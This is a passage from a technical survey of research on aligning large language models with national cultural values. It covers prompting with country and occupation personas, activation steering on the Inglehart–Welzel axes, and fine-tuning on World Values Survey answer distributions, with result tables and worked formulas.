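*Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models* (Eren, Cook and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test on five models with downloadable weights: Llama 3.3, Llama 4, Gemma 3 and two sizes of GPT-OSS. The prefix "You are a citizen of [country]" reduced the mean distance in all five, by 29% (Llama 4) to 56% (Llama 3.3). Naming a country therefore shifted the average position of ten models from three developers. Both studies averaged over several wordings, which partly guards against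 the instability that Khan and colleagues found in survey answers.

### Four newer models

Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, compared different ways of using a country's name in prompts to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B. They used 101 questions from the World Values Survey and 13 pairings of a language with a country: Arabic for Egypt, Jordan and Morocco; English for Great Britain, Kenya and the United States; Spanish for Argentina, Colombia and Mexico; French for Canada; Hindi for India; Russian for Russia; and Chinese for China. All four prompts used the local language. One named no country, while the others said that the user came from the country ("user"), told the model to answer as if it came from there ("persona"), or asked how someone from there would answer ("forecast"). The 21,008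 responses work out to one for each combination of question, pairing, prompt and model.

The researchers used a scale from 0 to 1 to measure the gap between each answer and the distribution of human answers. They used the Wasserstein distance for questions with ordered options and total variation for the rest. The table shows how much the gap shrank compared with an English prompt that named no country. Negative numbers mean the gap grew.

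| Model | Language only | User | Persona | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.034 | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

Forecasting worked best for every model except Claude, which did about equally well with all three country prompts. The forecasting prompt reduced the gap by 21% for GPT-5.4, 20% for Gemini, 11% for Qwen and 6% for Claude. These percentages make Claude look worse than it was, because it started closer to the human answers than Gemini did, and the two ended with similar gaps (0.293 for Claude and 0.291 for Gemini). Gemini also gave usable answers to only 79% of the forecasting questions, against 93% for Claude, and its score leaves out the rest. Many of Gemini's refusals were in Arabic.

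The remaining gaps are hard to interpret because a single answer cannot match a population that disagrees. In the previous section's worked example, the best single option was 0.80 places from the target, or 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1. GPT-5.4's remaining gap was also 0.27, so much of it may reflect disagreement among people rather than error by the model.

Language alone did almost nothing for Gemini and slightly worsened the match for the other three. Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025), in *Multilingual != Multicultural*, likewise argue that a model that is skilled in a language doesn't necessarily reflect the values of its speakers. Language can still affect advice. In *Language and cultural prompts influence large language models' responses*, models judged depression more severe and recommended a therapist more often when given the same information in English rather than Chinese.

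The countries that gained most were largely the same for all four models. Jordan came first for GPT-5.4, Gemini and Qwen, and Egypt, India, China, Kenya and Colombia also ranked high. These are the improvements under the forecasting prompt for three of the languages:

| | GPT-5.4 | Claude | Gemini | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egypt, Jordan and Morocco (average) | 0.114 | 0.036 | 0.121 | 0.088 |
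| India | 0.093 | 0.032 | 0.108 | 0.042 |
| Russia | 0.081 | 0.023 | 0.064 | 0.032 |

Prompting worked poorly for every model on Great Britain, Canada and the United States. GPT-5.4 improved by only 0.010, 0.018 and 0.025 respectively, and Qwen got worse by 0.020, 0.030 and 0.012. Qwen's changes made its answers worse on more questions than they improved. GPT-4o had a similar problem with Finland. When a country differs little from the model's default, the model needs to change only a few answers, but it seems to change too many.

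Religion was the easiest topic for all four models. In GPT-5.4 and Qwen, the gap on questions about religion and science shrank by 0.187, far more than the overall averages. Only GPT-5.4 adapted unusually well on redistribution and the role of the state, where Claude moved slightly in the wrong direction. Only Gemini adapted unusually well on whether work and economic security come first. Trust in institutions was difficult for most models. GPT-5.4 greatly overestimated it for India and missed the unusually high level in China.

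Models built for a particular language had no advantage for countries where that language is spoken. Under the forecasting prompt, Airavata, a Hindi model, improved by 0.031 for India, about the same as Claude. YandexGPT-5-Lite-8B improved by 0.010 for Russia, less than any of the four large models, and the Arabic model Jais-2-8B-Chat got worse by an average of 0.022 for the three Arab countries. The last two models have only 8 billion parameters, and their size may explain their weak results more than their training text does.

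The forecasting prompt is a good choice for simulating a survey, but its results are weak evidence of the values the model expresses. Someone adapting a chatbot for Jordanian users would probably start by telling it where the user comes from. In this test, that helped less than forecasting in every model, though the difference for Claude was negligible.

### Prompts that name a job

Many prompts give the model a profession but no country. In *Occupational Prompting Reveals Cultural Bias in Large Language Models*, Eren, Brennen and colleagues (2026) had the same five downloadable models answer the ten map questions as an average person in each of 234 occupations. Most answers stayed on the self-expression side of the map, near Protestant Europe. Within that region, they varied predictably by occupation. Answers as designers and counsellors were furthest toward self-expression, while answers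 as auditors and cybersecurity analysts moved toward the secular end and the Confucian countries. Answers as police officers and judges moved toward the middle, and answers as pastors moved toward the traditional end.

All five models showed the Western tilt, but their finer associations varied. For example, the occupations closest to Orthodox Europe were mostly in prisons, policing, law and insurance for Gemma 3 and the GPT-OSS models, but pipefitters and contractors for Llama 3.3. The researchers compiled the list of occupations with ChatGPT and had no survey of real people in those jobs for comparison. The results therefore show what the models associate with a job, but not whether the associations are accurate. They suggest that these models treat an accountant with no stated country roughly as a Western accountant.

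### Stereotype or knowledge?

A model that starts giving devout answers when told to answer as a Jordanian may only be repeating what outsiders say about Jordanians. Wedgwood and colleagues cite 2023 work by Durmus and colleagues in which a model gave stereotyped justifications in response to country prompts. The usual reply is that the model has learned more about the country than its role-play shows, and a better prompt would elicit it.

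There is good evidence that asking a model to answer as someone from another culture can fail to draw out what it has learned about that culture. GPT-5.4's answers moved only 0.012 closer to those of Russian respondents when it was asked to answer as if it came from Russia, but 0.081 closer when it was asked to predict a Russian's answers. The model must have contained the relevant knowledge both times. Czolgowski and Iyasele describe a similar result by Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto, who found that models could often state a group's distribution of opinions accurately but failed to reproduce it when answering one response at a time. *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a gap between models' answers to English prompts that state the culture and to local-language prompts that don't. The gap shrank sharply when the researchers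 put a culturally relevant word in front of the local-language question. However, some of those questions were about names and cities, and a model that has learned which names are common in a country hasn't necessarily learned what people there value.

Eren, Cook and colleagues used DSPy to search for better prompts. The program has a second model propose new wordings and keeps those that score best. The researchers used four fifths of the countries to choose the wording and measured the distance on the rest. The best method reduced the mean distance from 2.01 to 0.82 for Llama 4, and by 19% to 25% for Gemma 3 and the GPT-OSS models. For Llama 3.3, no optimised prompt beat the plain sentence about citizenship. The gains on countries that weren't used to choose the wording suggest that the models already had usable knowledge of them. But a wording that made every answer less Western would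 also help with most countries, and the study doesn't separate the two explanations.

The stereotype objection is stronger on topics where a country has no well-known reputation. Forecasting helped most on religion, where the differences between countries are famous, while trust in institutions such as the courts and the police stayed difficult. If the models had detailed knowledge that the right question could bring out, forecasting should have helped with both. Exaggeration, another mark of a stereotype, is less evident, at least in Gemma 4. Abels and colleagues found that when the model was told to answer as an average person from a country, it consistently moved too little toward that country's real position on the map.

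They tested twelve models on ten countries, including Moldova, Ghana, Jordan and the United Kingdom. For most pairs of model and country, their value personas predicted average answers better than country names or demographic personas did. The largest gains were for countries with little presence in training data, such as Ghana. Adding the nationality to a value persona made only a modest difference. However, some of the test questions are close to those used to build the personas. For example, a persona that describes how important God is to someone makes it easy to predict how important religion is to them. *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement* (2026) tried a more elaborate method, also built on personas with survey-based values, on two other benchmarks. With a small Qwen model, the method did no better than naming the country.

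The objection applies most strongly to disagreement within a country. When Abels and colleagues simulated 2,000 respondents for each prompt, many landed on the same few points of the map, while real respondents were spread widely. Value personas increased the variety, but real respondents still varied much more.

Turning up the *temperature*, the setting that makes a model's choices more random, spreads the answers but also tends to pull the average toward the middle of the scale. Abels and colleagues therefore add a correction:

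qₖ ∝ pₖ^(1/T) × exp(β rₖ)

Here pₖ is the model's probability for option k, rₖ is the option's number on the scale, and qₖ is the adjusted probability. T is the temperature, and β is the value that keeps the mean unchanged. Suppose a model gives 5%, 85%, 8% and 2% to options 1 to 4, with a mean of 2.07. A temperature of 2 alone lowers the second option's probability to 59% but raises the mean to 2.22. With β at about −0.25, the second option gets 61% and the mean returns to 2.07.

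The adjusted answers matched the spread of human answers much more closely. The formula corrects the total amount of disagreement, but it doesn't account for who disagrees with whom or why. It also requires human data, because the researchers set the temperature for each question using human answers to the other questions, and built the personas from the same survey. No such survey data is available for England in 1913.

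## Steering internal activations

A prompt can influence a model only through words. Anyone who has downloaded a model can also change the numbers it computes as it processes and generates text, a technique called *activation steering*. Most commercial chatbots don't offer the access this requires.

A language model processes text in a stack of layers, about 30 in a small model. For each token it keeps a list of a few thousand numbers, called *activations*. Each layer computes an update from these numbers and adds it to them, and after the last layer the model converts the result into probabilities for the next token. Changing the activations at a middle layer therefore affects everything the later layers compute.

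### How to build and use a steering vector

The researcher first writes pairs of texts that differ in one respect, for example the same situation followed by a secular choice and by a traditional one. The model reads them all, and the researcher records the activations at one layer and averages the differences:

v = (1/n) Σ (aᵢ⁺ − aᵢ⁻)

Here aᵢ⁺ and aᵢ⁻ are the activations for the two versions of pair i, and n is the number of pairs. Whatever the two versions share, such as the topic, largely cancels out. When the model later answers a new question, the researcher adds a multiple of v to the activations h at the same layer:

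h′ = h + αv

The number α sets the strength, and a negative α pushes the other way.

Suppose the list had only two numbers. In two dilemmas, the activations are (3, 1) and (5, 3) after the secular choices, and (2, 0) and (2, 2) after the traditional ones. The means are (4, 2) and (2, 1), so their difference is v = (2, 1). On a new dilemma, the model's activations are (1, 1). With α = 0.5, they become (1, 1) + 0.5 × (2, 1) = (2, 1.5).

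Suppose also that the later layers choose the secular option with probability 1/(1 + e^−(h₁ − 1.5)), where h₁ is the first number. Steering raises that probability from 38% to 62%. Suppose the second number, h₂, controls self-expression through the same formula, with h₂ − 1 in place of h₁ − 1.5. Steering then also raises the probability of a self-expressive choice from 50% to 62%, even though every pair was about religion and tradition. Using (2, 0) instead of (2, 1) would avoid this side effect. But in a real model, a value is usually spread over many numbers, and researchers don't know in advance which combination to leave out.

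Researchers have to find the layer and the strength, α, by trial. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) tested 50 behaviours and found that a larger gap between the positive and negative activations did not meaningfully predict better control. Steering has little effect if α is too small and makes the text repetitive or incoherent if α is too large. Researchers check for this damage with *perplexity*, a measure of how improbable a text is to a model, and give the steered model an ordinary knowledge test to see whether it has lost other abilities.

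### Turning survey questions into dilemmas

Dang, Kieu and Masud (2026), in *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models*, applied the method to both Inglehart–Welzel axes. They first changed how they measured values, because direct survey questions worked badly on their small models. Llama refused 10% of the questions with a simple country prompt and 30% with a detailed one. Qwen answered 40% of the questions with a 5 or 6 out of 10, whatever country the prompt named.

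The researchers therefore used *scenario-based probing*, which asks the model to make a decision instead of asking about its values directly. For example, they told the model that its company might replace religious holidays with elective ones and asked whether it would support or oppose the plan, rather than asking how important religion is. Gemini 2.5 Flash drafted dilemmas about family, workplace and legal matters for the ten questions behind the map. The researchers kept 600, using half to build the vectors and half for testing.

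The model answers A or B, and its score is the probability of the secular or self-expressive option:

P = e^z₊ / (e^z₊ + e^z₋)

where z₊ and z₋ are the raw scores that the model gives to the two letters just before it answers. The researchers assigned the letters at random, averaged the results and converted them into a position on the map.

Two people and Claude Opus 4.7 checked the 300 test dilemmas for relevance, neutrality and realism, and 296 passed by majority vote. Among 65 Vietnamese respondents, decisions on the dilemmas were significantly related to survey answers for six of the ten questions, though for one of the six, trust, the correlation was negative (−0.30). The dilemmas about happiness, petitions, national pride and national goals showed no significant relationship, so a position computed from all ten questions' dilemmas is only loosely comparable to one computed from the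 survey.

### Three models and four countries

The study used Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen3 4B and Gemma 3 4B, with Denmark, India, Mexico and Vietnam as targets. The researchers tried each layer separately and kept the four that changed the answers most. These were layers 8, 9, 11 and 12 of 28 in Llama, 16 to 19 of 36 in Qwen, and 12 to 15 of 34 in Gemma. The vectors contained nothing about any country. In all three models, the effect levelled off at an α of about 0.5 to 0.6.

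The researchers tested the vectors alone and together with country prompts. The detailed prompt described a person, such as Minh from Vietnam, whose answers to the ten questions matched the country's averages. The table gives the model's distance from the country's real position on the map without steering, with the detailed prompt alone, and with the detailed prompt and a vector.

| Target | Qwen | Llama | Gemma |
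|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 2.08 → 2.03 → 0.48 | 1.71 → 1.68 → 1.30 | 2.14 → 1.19 → 1.63 |
| India | 3.59 → 2.40 → 0.63 | 2.45 → 2.20 → 1.86 | 3.66 → 2.55 → 0.75 |
| Mexico | 3.81 → 3.48 → 0.59 | 2.65 → 2.76 → 2.05 | 3.90 → 3.02 → 1.60 |
| Vietnam | 2.97 → 2.87 → 0.30 | 1.80 → 1.53 → 1.14 | 3.05 → 1.18 → 1.67 |

Combining the vector with the country prompt removed an average of 84% of Qwen's distance, 56% of Gemma's and 26% of Llama's. On average, this worked better than the vector alone in all three models. But for Gemma, adding the vector to the prompt made the match with Denmark and Vietnam worse. A second version, with a vector built while the model was reading the country prompt, brought Gemma to 0.96 from Vietnam but left it 2.09 from Denmark, close to its starting distance.

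Qwen's results are less impressive than they look because the test was lenient. The detailed prompt included the country's answers to the questions on which the dilemmas were based, and the researchers chose α separately for each country to minimise the distance from its known position, using dilemmas from the training half. The results show that they could move Qwen close to a given point on the map, but not that it would answer other questions as Vietnamese people do. The prompts also seem to contain a mistake, possibly a reversed scale. All four describe an unhappy person, and the Mexican is "Not at all happy", although Mexicans and Danes usually report being happy in surveys.

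Steering moderately reduced the models' general performance. On 1,000 questions from Global-MMLU, a multilingual test of knowledge and reasoning, the vector alone lowered accuracy from 58.5% to 56.1% for Llama, from 73.4% to 70.7% for Qwen and from 60.8% to 56.4% for Gemma. The detailed prompt alone lowered Gemma's accuracy just as much, and its accuracy fell to 53.0% with the second kind of vector. Perplexity stayed near normal at α = 0.2 and rose at higher strengths.

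### Pushing on one axis moves the other

The study's main finding is that the two axes did not move independently. A vector built from dilemmas about tradition also shifted the answers to dilemmas about self-expression, and the reverse. Dang and colleagues measure this with an *entanglement ratio*:

E = |unintended shift| / |intended shift|

A ratio of 0 means only the intended axis moved, and a ratio of 1 means both moved equally far. In the two-number example above, E is 0.5 because one probability rose by 24 points and the other by 12.

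| Model | Vector alone | Vector and prompt | Vector alone, family dilemmas | Vector alone, workplace dilemmas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.88 |
| Llama | 0.72 | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.81 |
| Qwen | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.73 |

If both vectors had a ratio of 0.77 and the shifts went the same way, the vectors would move the model in directions only about 15 degrees apart, even though the axes are at right angles.

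The two axes are also correlated across countries in the survey data (0.474), so more secular societies tend to value self-expression more. The first version of *Cultural Value Alignment Via Latent Activation Steering in Large Language Models* (Dang and Masud, 2026) argued that the coupling in the models was not an algorithmic artifact and that it confirmed the models had absorbed this human pattern. The later version says only that the coupling is "not necessarily an artifact", which fits the evidence better.

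A model that learned from human writing could well have learned that the two kinds of values go together. The coupling also appeared when the researchers used only prompts, so it can't come entirely from the vectors. But its size doesn't quite match the correlation of 0.474 between the two axes across countries. With both axes measured in standard deviations, that correlation means that a country one unit further along one axis is on average 0.474 units further along the other, while the vectors alone produced ratios of 0.72 to 0.81. The ratio also ignores the direction of a shift, so it would be just as high if a model became more secular and less self-expressive, the opposite of the human pattern. Half the time, even a shift in a random direction on the map would have a ratio below 1.

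It is also unclear whether the vectors worked as intended. At α = 0.2, the vector for self-expression moved Llama toward survival values in all three settings. It moved Qwen toward self-expression in workplace dilemmas and toward survival in legal ones, so the total shift was almost zero. A reversed sign somewhere in the calculation could explain Llama's result but not Qwen's mixed one.

Steering a model toward one behaviour often changes others, even where no survey would predict it. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026) steered three models toward about 50 behaviours each, such as thoroughness or taking initiative, and measured the effect on 67. For 33% to 50% of the pairs tested, steering toward one behaviour changed the other. Sometimes the effect reversed depending on which behaviour was steered. In one model, steering toward thoroughness made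 it admit uncertainty more often, but steering toward admitting uncertainty made it less thorough. One pattern, roughly long and helpful answers versus short ones, explained 64% of the variation. If steering toward one value changes another, that is therefore only weak evidence that the model has learned how the two are related in human societies.

### A test that could separate the explanations

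The coupling could come from the dilemmas, from the disturbance that steering causes, or from associations inside the model. Only the last could reflect the human correlation, and even then the model might have learned associations that people don't have.

*Value Entanglement* (Cho, Li and Leshinskaya, 2026) found that some language models confuse morality with grammar when rating sentences. The study used 17 descriptions of actions, from very immoral to very moral, each written in four versions with increasing numbers of grammatical errors. Human ratings of morality and grammar were almost unrelated across the 68 sentences (r = 0.05), but the correlation was 0.46 in Qwen2.5 7B. On a scale from −10 to 10, Qwen rated the grammar of two flawless sentences at −3.77 for one about abandoning one's children and 9.29 for one about paying for clean water. Interfering with the direction for morality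 inside the models corrected the confusion.

The same design would work for the two axes. Researchers could write dilemmas whose options differ on only one axis, such as a couple choosing between a church wedding and a civil one at the same price and with both families' approval. Human raters would confirm that the options don't differ on self-expression. If a vector built from such pairs shifted the model's answers only on the intended axis, the original dilemmas had caused the shift on the other. If it still shifted both, researchers could check whether the unintended shift matched the survey data in direction, size and the questions affected. For example, if answers on abortion and homosexuality moved together but answers on trust did not, they could check whether survey respondents' answers show the same pattern of correlations.

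The test would also need random vectors of the same length as v, which Dang and colleagues don't report using. Any disturbance that makes a model less certain between A and B pulls its scores toward 0.5 on both axes. Because the unsteered models scored far toward the secular and self-expressive ends, this effect alone would bring them closer to India or Mexico and look like coupling. It can't be the whole explanation, because a negative α reversed the movement. Random vectors would show how much it contributes.

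A vector can also push a model toward a particular answer letter. Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, built vectors from questions about social norms in which A meant taboo, B normal and C expected, then reassigned the letters. In all five new arrangements, the vectors pushed the model more toward the old letter than toward the intended meaning. On another set of moral judgements, they pushed it more toward the meaning. If letters are assigned at random, as in the study by Dang and colleagues, a push toward A would again move positions on both axes toward the middle. Dang and colleagues' vectors are less exposed to this problem because they came from texts without answer letters. When Gao and colleagues took their vectors from the text before the answer options, the effect fell by 98%.

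Other ways of building vectors might reduce the coupling between axes. Bounhar, Elbadry and colleagues (2026) argue in *YaPO* that ordinary vectors mix several factors, which is a particular problem for cultures with similar values. They propose learning vectors that use only a few internal features. *SteeringSafety* (2025) found that two methods of extracting a vector for the same behaviour had different side effects. If the coupling also changed with the method, that would be evidence that it doesn't simply mirror human values.

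Coupling doesn't always prevent a model from getting close to its target. Mexico and Vietnam lie in opposite quarters of the map, and Qwen came within 0.6 of both when it also had the detailed prompt.

As with unsteered models, multiple-choice results may not carry over to free text. Gao and colleagues tested published steering vectors on two Llama 2 models. A vector for refusing requests had a large effect on multiple-choice answers but did not increase refusals in open-ended ones. A vector for flattery increased flattery in open-ended answers but did not have a large effect on multiple-choice ones.

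### Steering toward cultural knowledge

Some researchers steer models toward facts about a culture rather than its values. The question of which sport men in Ireland most like to watch has an accepted answer (football), so researchers can score the model's answer as right or wrong. There is no accepted answer to whether children should obey, and a model can correctly report what most Egyptians think about it while giving a different answer when asked for its own view.

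Al Ghussin, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), in *DFKI-MLT at SemEval-2026 TASK 7*, entered a steered model in a competition on cultural knowledge. They computed a vector for each language by averaging the activations on up to 1,000 sentences in that language and subtracting the average for the other languages. The sentences came from FLORES, a collection of translated texts, and were not chosen for their cultural content. They reasoned that steering the model toward Arabic might also bring out what it had learned from Arabic text about life in Egypt. They added the vector at layer 26 of Qwen2.5-72B and named the region in the prompt.

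The system answered 86.96% of the multiple-choice questions correctly and placed 7th of 17 teams, but most of that accuracy came from the model's own knowledge. In later comparisons with the unsteered model, the vectors raised accuracy by at most 1.5 percentage points for a single region and lowered it in other cases. The average gain for any one configuration was below half a point. Random vectors had almost no effect, so the effect of the language vectors was specific to them, but it didn't reliably improve accuracy. The language vectors also can't distinguish countries that share a language, so the system used the same Spanish vector for Mexico and Ecuador, for example.

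Vectors built from cultural material have done better. *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* compared activations on the same question with and without its cultural context. A vector built this way for typical names also helped the model choose the right cities, and it worked across languages. The steered stories were as varied as those written without a country in the prompt, whereas naming the country made stories more alike. In *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation*, Khanuja, Liu and colleagues (2026) built vectors from internal features that distinguish countries, such as one related to olive oil. Two AI judges compared steered texts from Gemma 2 9B with texts it wrote when the prompt named the country. They found the steered texts more faithful to the culture in 48% of comparisons and less faithful in 24%.

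## Fine-tuning on survey answers and cultural data

Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, unlike a prompt or a steering vector. Researchers train an existing model on examples of how a population answers questions. Most of these models still need the country's name in the prompt, because one model usually has to give answers for several countries.

### What the training examples look like

The simplest training example pairs a survey question with one answer. *CultureLLM* (Li, Sitaram and colleagues, 2024) took 50 questions from the World Values Survey, such as whether men make better political leaders than women. The answer to that question is "strongly agree" in the Arabic training set, which averages answers from Jordan and Iraq, and "disagree" in the English one. Because 50 examples are too few, GPT-4 reworded each question while the answer stayed the same. A program kept the new wordings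 whose cosine similarity to the original was above 0.8. Some of these still changed the meaning. In one, the wish to make one's parents proud became a wish to bring "vanity" to them.

A training example can also contain the full distribution of answers. In *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2025) ask the model how someone from Andorra would describe their interest in politics. The target is 15.16% for "very interested", 29.02% for "somewhat", 28.31% for "not very" and 27.51% for "not at all".

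Other researchers train on longer texts because survey answers, as *From Surveys to Narratives* (2025) argues, lack the context that would help a model act on a value in a practical task. In *Cultural Learning-Based Culture Adaptation of Language Models*, Liu, Korhonen and Gurevych (2025) had a model generate conversations that reflect a culture's social norms, and trained on these instead of survey answers. They tested the result on 44 WVS questions about social values, norms and stereotypes, chosen because this group was closest to the training text. Li and colleagues point out that a model that generates training examples may have a cultural bias of its own.

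### Why one answer is not enough

Training reduces a *loss*, a number that measures how far the model's output is from the example. For a single answer y, the usual loss is *cross-entropy*:

L = −log p(y)

For a distribution, Cao and colleagues use the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

L = Σ qᵢ log(qᵢ / pᵢ)

Here qᵢ is the share of people who chose option i, and pᵢ is the model's probability for it, read from the first token of the answer.

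Suppose a model gives each of the four options in the Andorran question a probability of 25%. A training step changes each option's raw score in proportion to its target minus the model's probability for it. If the model is trained only on the most common answer, that answer has a target of 1 and the others have a target of 0.

| Option | Survey share | Push toward the option, one answer as target | Push toward the option, distribution as target |
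|---|---|---|---|
| Very interested | 15.2% | −0.25 | −0.10 |
| Somewhat interested | 29.0% | +0.75 | +0.04 |
| Not very interested | 28.3% | −0.25 | +0.03 |
| Not at all interested | 27.5% | −0.25 | +0.03 |

If the target is only the most common answer, training raises the probability of "somewhat interested" until it reaches 100%. The trained model then gives no probability to the answers chosen by the other 71% of Andorrans, even though "somewhat interested" led the next option by less than one percentage point. Training on the full distribution of answers instead stops adjusting the probabilities once they match the survey.

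Cross-entropy has this effect only if the researcher has reduced the population to one answer. If the training set had one example per respondent, 15% of the examples would push the model toward "very interested", 29% toward "somewhat interested", and so on. The average push toward each answer would equal the one in the last column.

Several of these studies use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), the method that made Bielik's training so cheap. A layer's weights form large tables of numbers. LoRA leaves such a table, W, unchanged and adds the product of two narrow ones:

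W′ = W + (α/r)BA

If W has 4,096 rows and columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. With r = 16, B and A together contain about 131,000, or 0.8% as many, and only these change during training. α scales their effect. The same update to W applies to every prompt, so training on one group's answers can change the model's answers for every group.

### From CultureLLM to answer distributions

Li and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 separately for nine languages, at about $6 per model, and once for all nine together. They evaluated the models on 59 existing test sets in those languages, mostly for detecting offensive, hateful, biased or spam text. The average F1 score, a measure of accuracy that accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, was 8.1% higher than for ordinary GPT-3.5. They didn't test whether the models' survey answers had changed.

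New tasks like these are a harder test than new questions from the same survey. But the result is weak evidence about values, because Jordanian opinions about political leaders seem unlikely to help a model recognise spam. Some of the gain may come from practice at giving short, definite answers.

Cao and colleagues trained seven models directly on survey answers to 150 questions from 46 countries. They held back other questions, eight African countries and a group of countries with medium GDP, and tested new questions separately from new countries. The table shows the results for two versions of Llama 3 8B, scored as 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence, so higher is better.

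| Test | Base model, before → after | Instruction-tuned model, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| New questions, trained countries | 0.749 → 0.770 | 0.585 → 0.777 |
| Trained questions, African countries | 0.768 → 0.858 | 0.650 → 0.881 |
| New questions, African countries | 0.759 → 0.773 | 0.589 → 0.783 |
| Trained questions, medium-GDP countries | 0.781 → 0.877 | 0.657 → 0.890 |
| New questions, medium-GDP countries | 0.770 → 0.781 | 0.584 → 0.784 |

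Predicting answers for new countries was much easier than predicting answers to new questions. A model that has learned how 46 countries answer a question can make a good guess about a 47th, because people in different countries often answer alike. On new questions, the base model gained only 0.011 to 0.021. The instruction-tuned model gained about 0.2, but it started far lower and ended in almost the same place. Ahnert and colleagues had found that first-token probabilities are an unreliable way to read a model's survey answers, so much of this gain may come from fixing the output format.

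The researchers also replaced the country in each test prompt with another one at random, and the seven models kept between 47% and 90% of their improvement. The instruction-tuned Llama, for example, averaged 0.613 before training and 0.823 after it, and still scored 0.786 with the wrong countries, which is 82% of the gain. Much of what the models learned was therefore how people in general spread their answers over the options. The improvement carried over to a different survey, the Pew Global Attitudes Survey, but even the fine-tuned models' predictions varied less between countries than the real answers do.

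### Training for particular groups and countries

Czolgowski and Iyasele's training shifted Bielik's largest errors from Americans to elderly Chinese. They tested their models on only one question, which asked people to rate how important God is in their lives from 1 to 10. They removed all religious questions from the training data and trained the models on each group's most common answer to the remaining questions. The training data therefore excluded the test question but included answers from all five groups used in the test.

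Bielik's error fell by 14% to 21% for the five American groups it trained on and by an average of 10% for Slovak groups, but rose by 50% for Chinese ones. The average answer to the question is 6.7 in the United States, 6.4 in Slovakia and 2.8 in China, so a general shift toward higher numbers would explain all three changes. Czolgowski and Iyasele describe such a shift but also conclude that the model learned transferable cultural patterns. The evidence for that conclusion is weak, because learning something specific about Americans should not have changed the model's answers for the Chinese.

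The same method failed on Qwen3-4B. Training it on five Chinese groups increased its error for four of them, and the average change across all five was an increase of 13.9%. The researchers suspect that the model was too small, or that its earlier preference training made it harder to change. Two models and one question are too little evidence to determine the cause.

Muthugala, Supryadi and colleagues (2026), in *LKValues*, built training data for Sri Lanka. They asked 205 volunteers in an online survey about 51 candidate values and kept the 40 that more than half endorsed. GPT-5-Mini then searched Sri Lankan news from 2009 to 2023 for situations that involved these values and turned those situations into about 150,000 short scenarios, each with an explanation of how the situation supports a value. Google Translate produced the Sinhala versions.

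The test had 1,000 new questions about the same 40 values. Each gave two statements and asked whether the first, the second, both or neither was justifiable. The figures below are averages of the English and Sinhala results. The "valid answers" columns leave out replies that didn't fit the required format.

| Model | All questions, before → after | Valid answers only, before → after |
|---|---|---|
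| Qwen3.5 4B, all weights trained | 61.0% → 86.3% | 74.6% → 86.3% |
| Qwen3.5 4B, LoRA | 61.0% → 79.0% | 74.6% → 79.5% |
| Qwen3.5 9B, LoRA | 64.5% → 73.6% | 74.8% → 74.5% |
| Aya-Expanse 8B, LoRA | 73.4% → 56.9% | 73.5% → 57.0% |

Under full training, more than half of the smaller Qwen's improvement and all of the larger one's came from learning the answer format. Aya-Expanse did worse on the test after training, although it wrote better English explanations than the other fine-tuned models. Muthugala and colleagues attribute this decline to a mismatch between the training task, which was writing explanations, and the test, which was choosing a label.

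The test may also not be very specific to Sri Lanka. Gemma 4 31B scored 95.3% without this training, and telling models to judge by Sri Lankan rather than universal values made little difference. Many of the 40 values, such as determination and health, are popular nearly everywhere. By design, the data also leaves out disagreement. A value that 51% endorsed counts the same as one that 95% endorsed, and every explanation supports its value. Tamil speakers could take the survey in their own language, but the training data and the test contain no Tamil.

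*ACE-Align* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) aims to preserve the differences between groups within a country. It describes people by gender, education, marital status and whether they live in a town, and trains the model to reproduce how answers change when one of these traits changes.

Suppose married rural women without a degree choose the four options of a question in shares of 25%, 30%, 25% and 20%, and women who differ only in having a degree choose them in shares of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%. The shift from the first group to the second is +15, 0, −5 and −10 percentage points. The researchers compute the running totals of this shift along the scale, 15, 15, 10 and 0, and do the same for the model's shift. The loss is the average absolute difference between the two sets of totals. A model that answers identically for both groups has a shift of zero, so its loss is (0.15 + 0.15 + 0.10 + 0)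 / 4 = 0.10. Since many distributions can produce the same shift, the researchers add a cross-entropy loss on each group's most common answer.

One study compared several kinds of training on Llama 3.1 8B. Its score is 100 minus the Wasserstein distance, expressed as a percentage of its maximum, averaged over 14 countries.

| Training | People described by one trait | People described by four traits |
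|---|---|---|
| None | 81.25 | 80.60 |
| Most common answer only | 80.30 | 79.33 |
| Shifts only | 82.68 | 82.36 |
| Full distribution (the method of Cao and colleagues) | 84.49 | 83.79 |
| ACE-Align (shifts and most common answer) | 85.87 | 85.42 |

Training on the most common answer left the model further from the survey than no training, as expected from the arithmetic for Andorra. This training is the same as CultureLLM's method without the rewordings. ACE-Align did best on average, but in Ethiopia with one trait it scored 79.33, below the 83.48 for full-distribution training.

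All the training data came from the WVS. For 11 of the 14 countries, the researchers tested the models on another survey, the International Social Survey Programme, using new questions for countries already in the training data. With one trait, ACE-Align gained an average of about 3.7 points on this test. That survey had no comparable data for Egypt, Ethiopia and Nigeria, so the researchers used held-out WVS data for them, and the gain was about 7.9 points. The overall average gain of 4.6 points therefore combines results from a harder test and an easier one.

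### A closer match with less diversity

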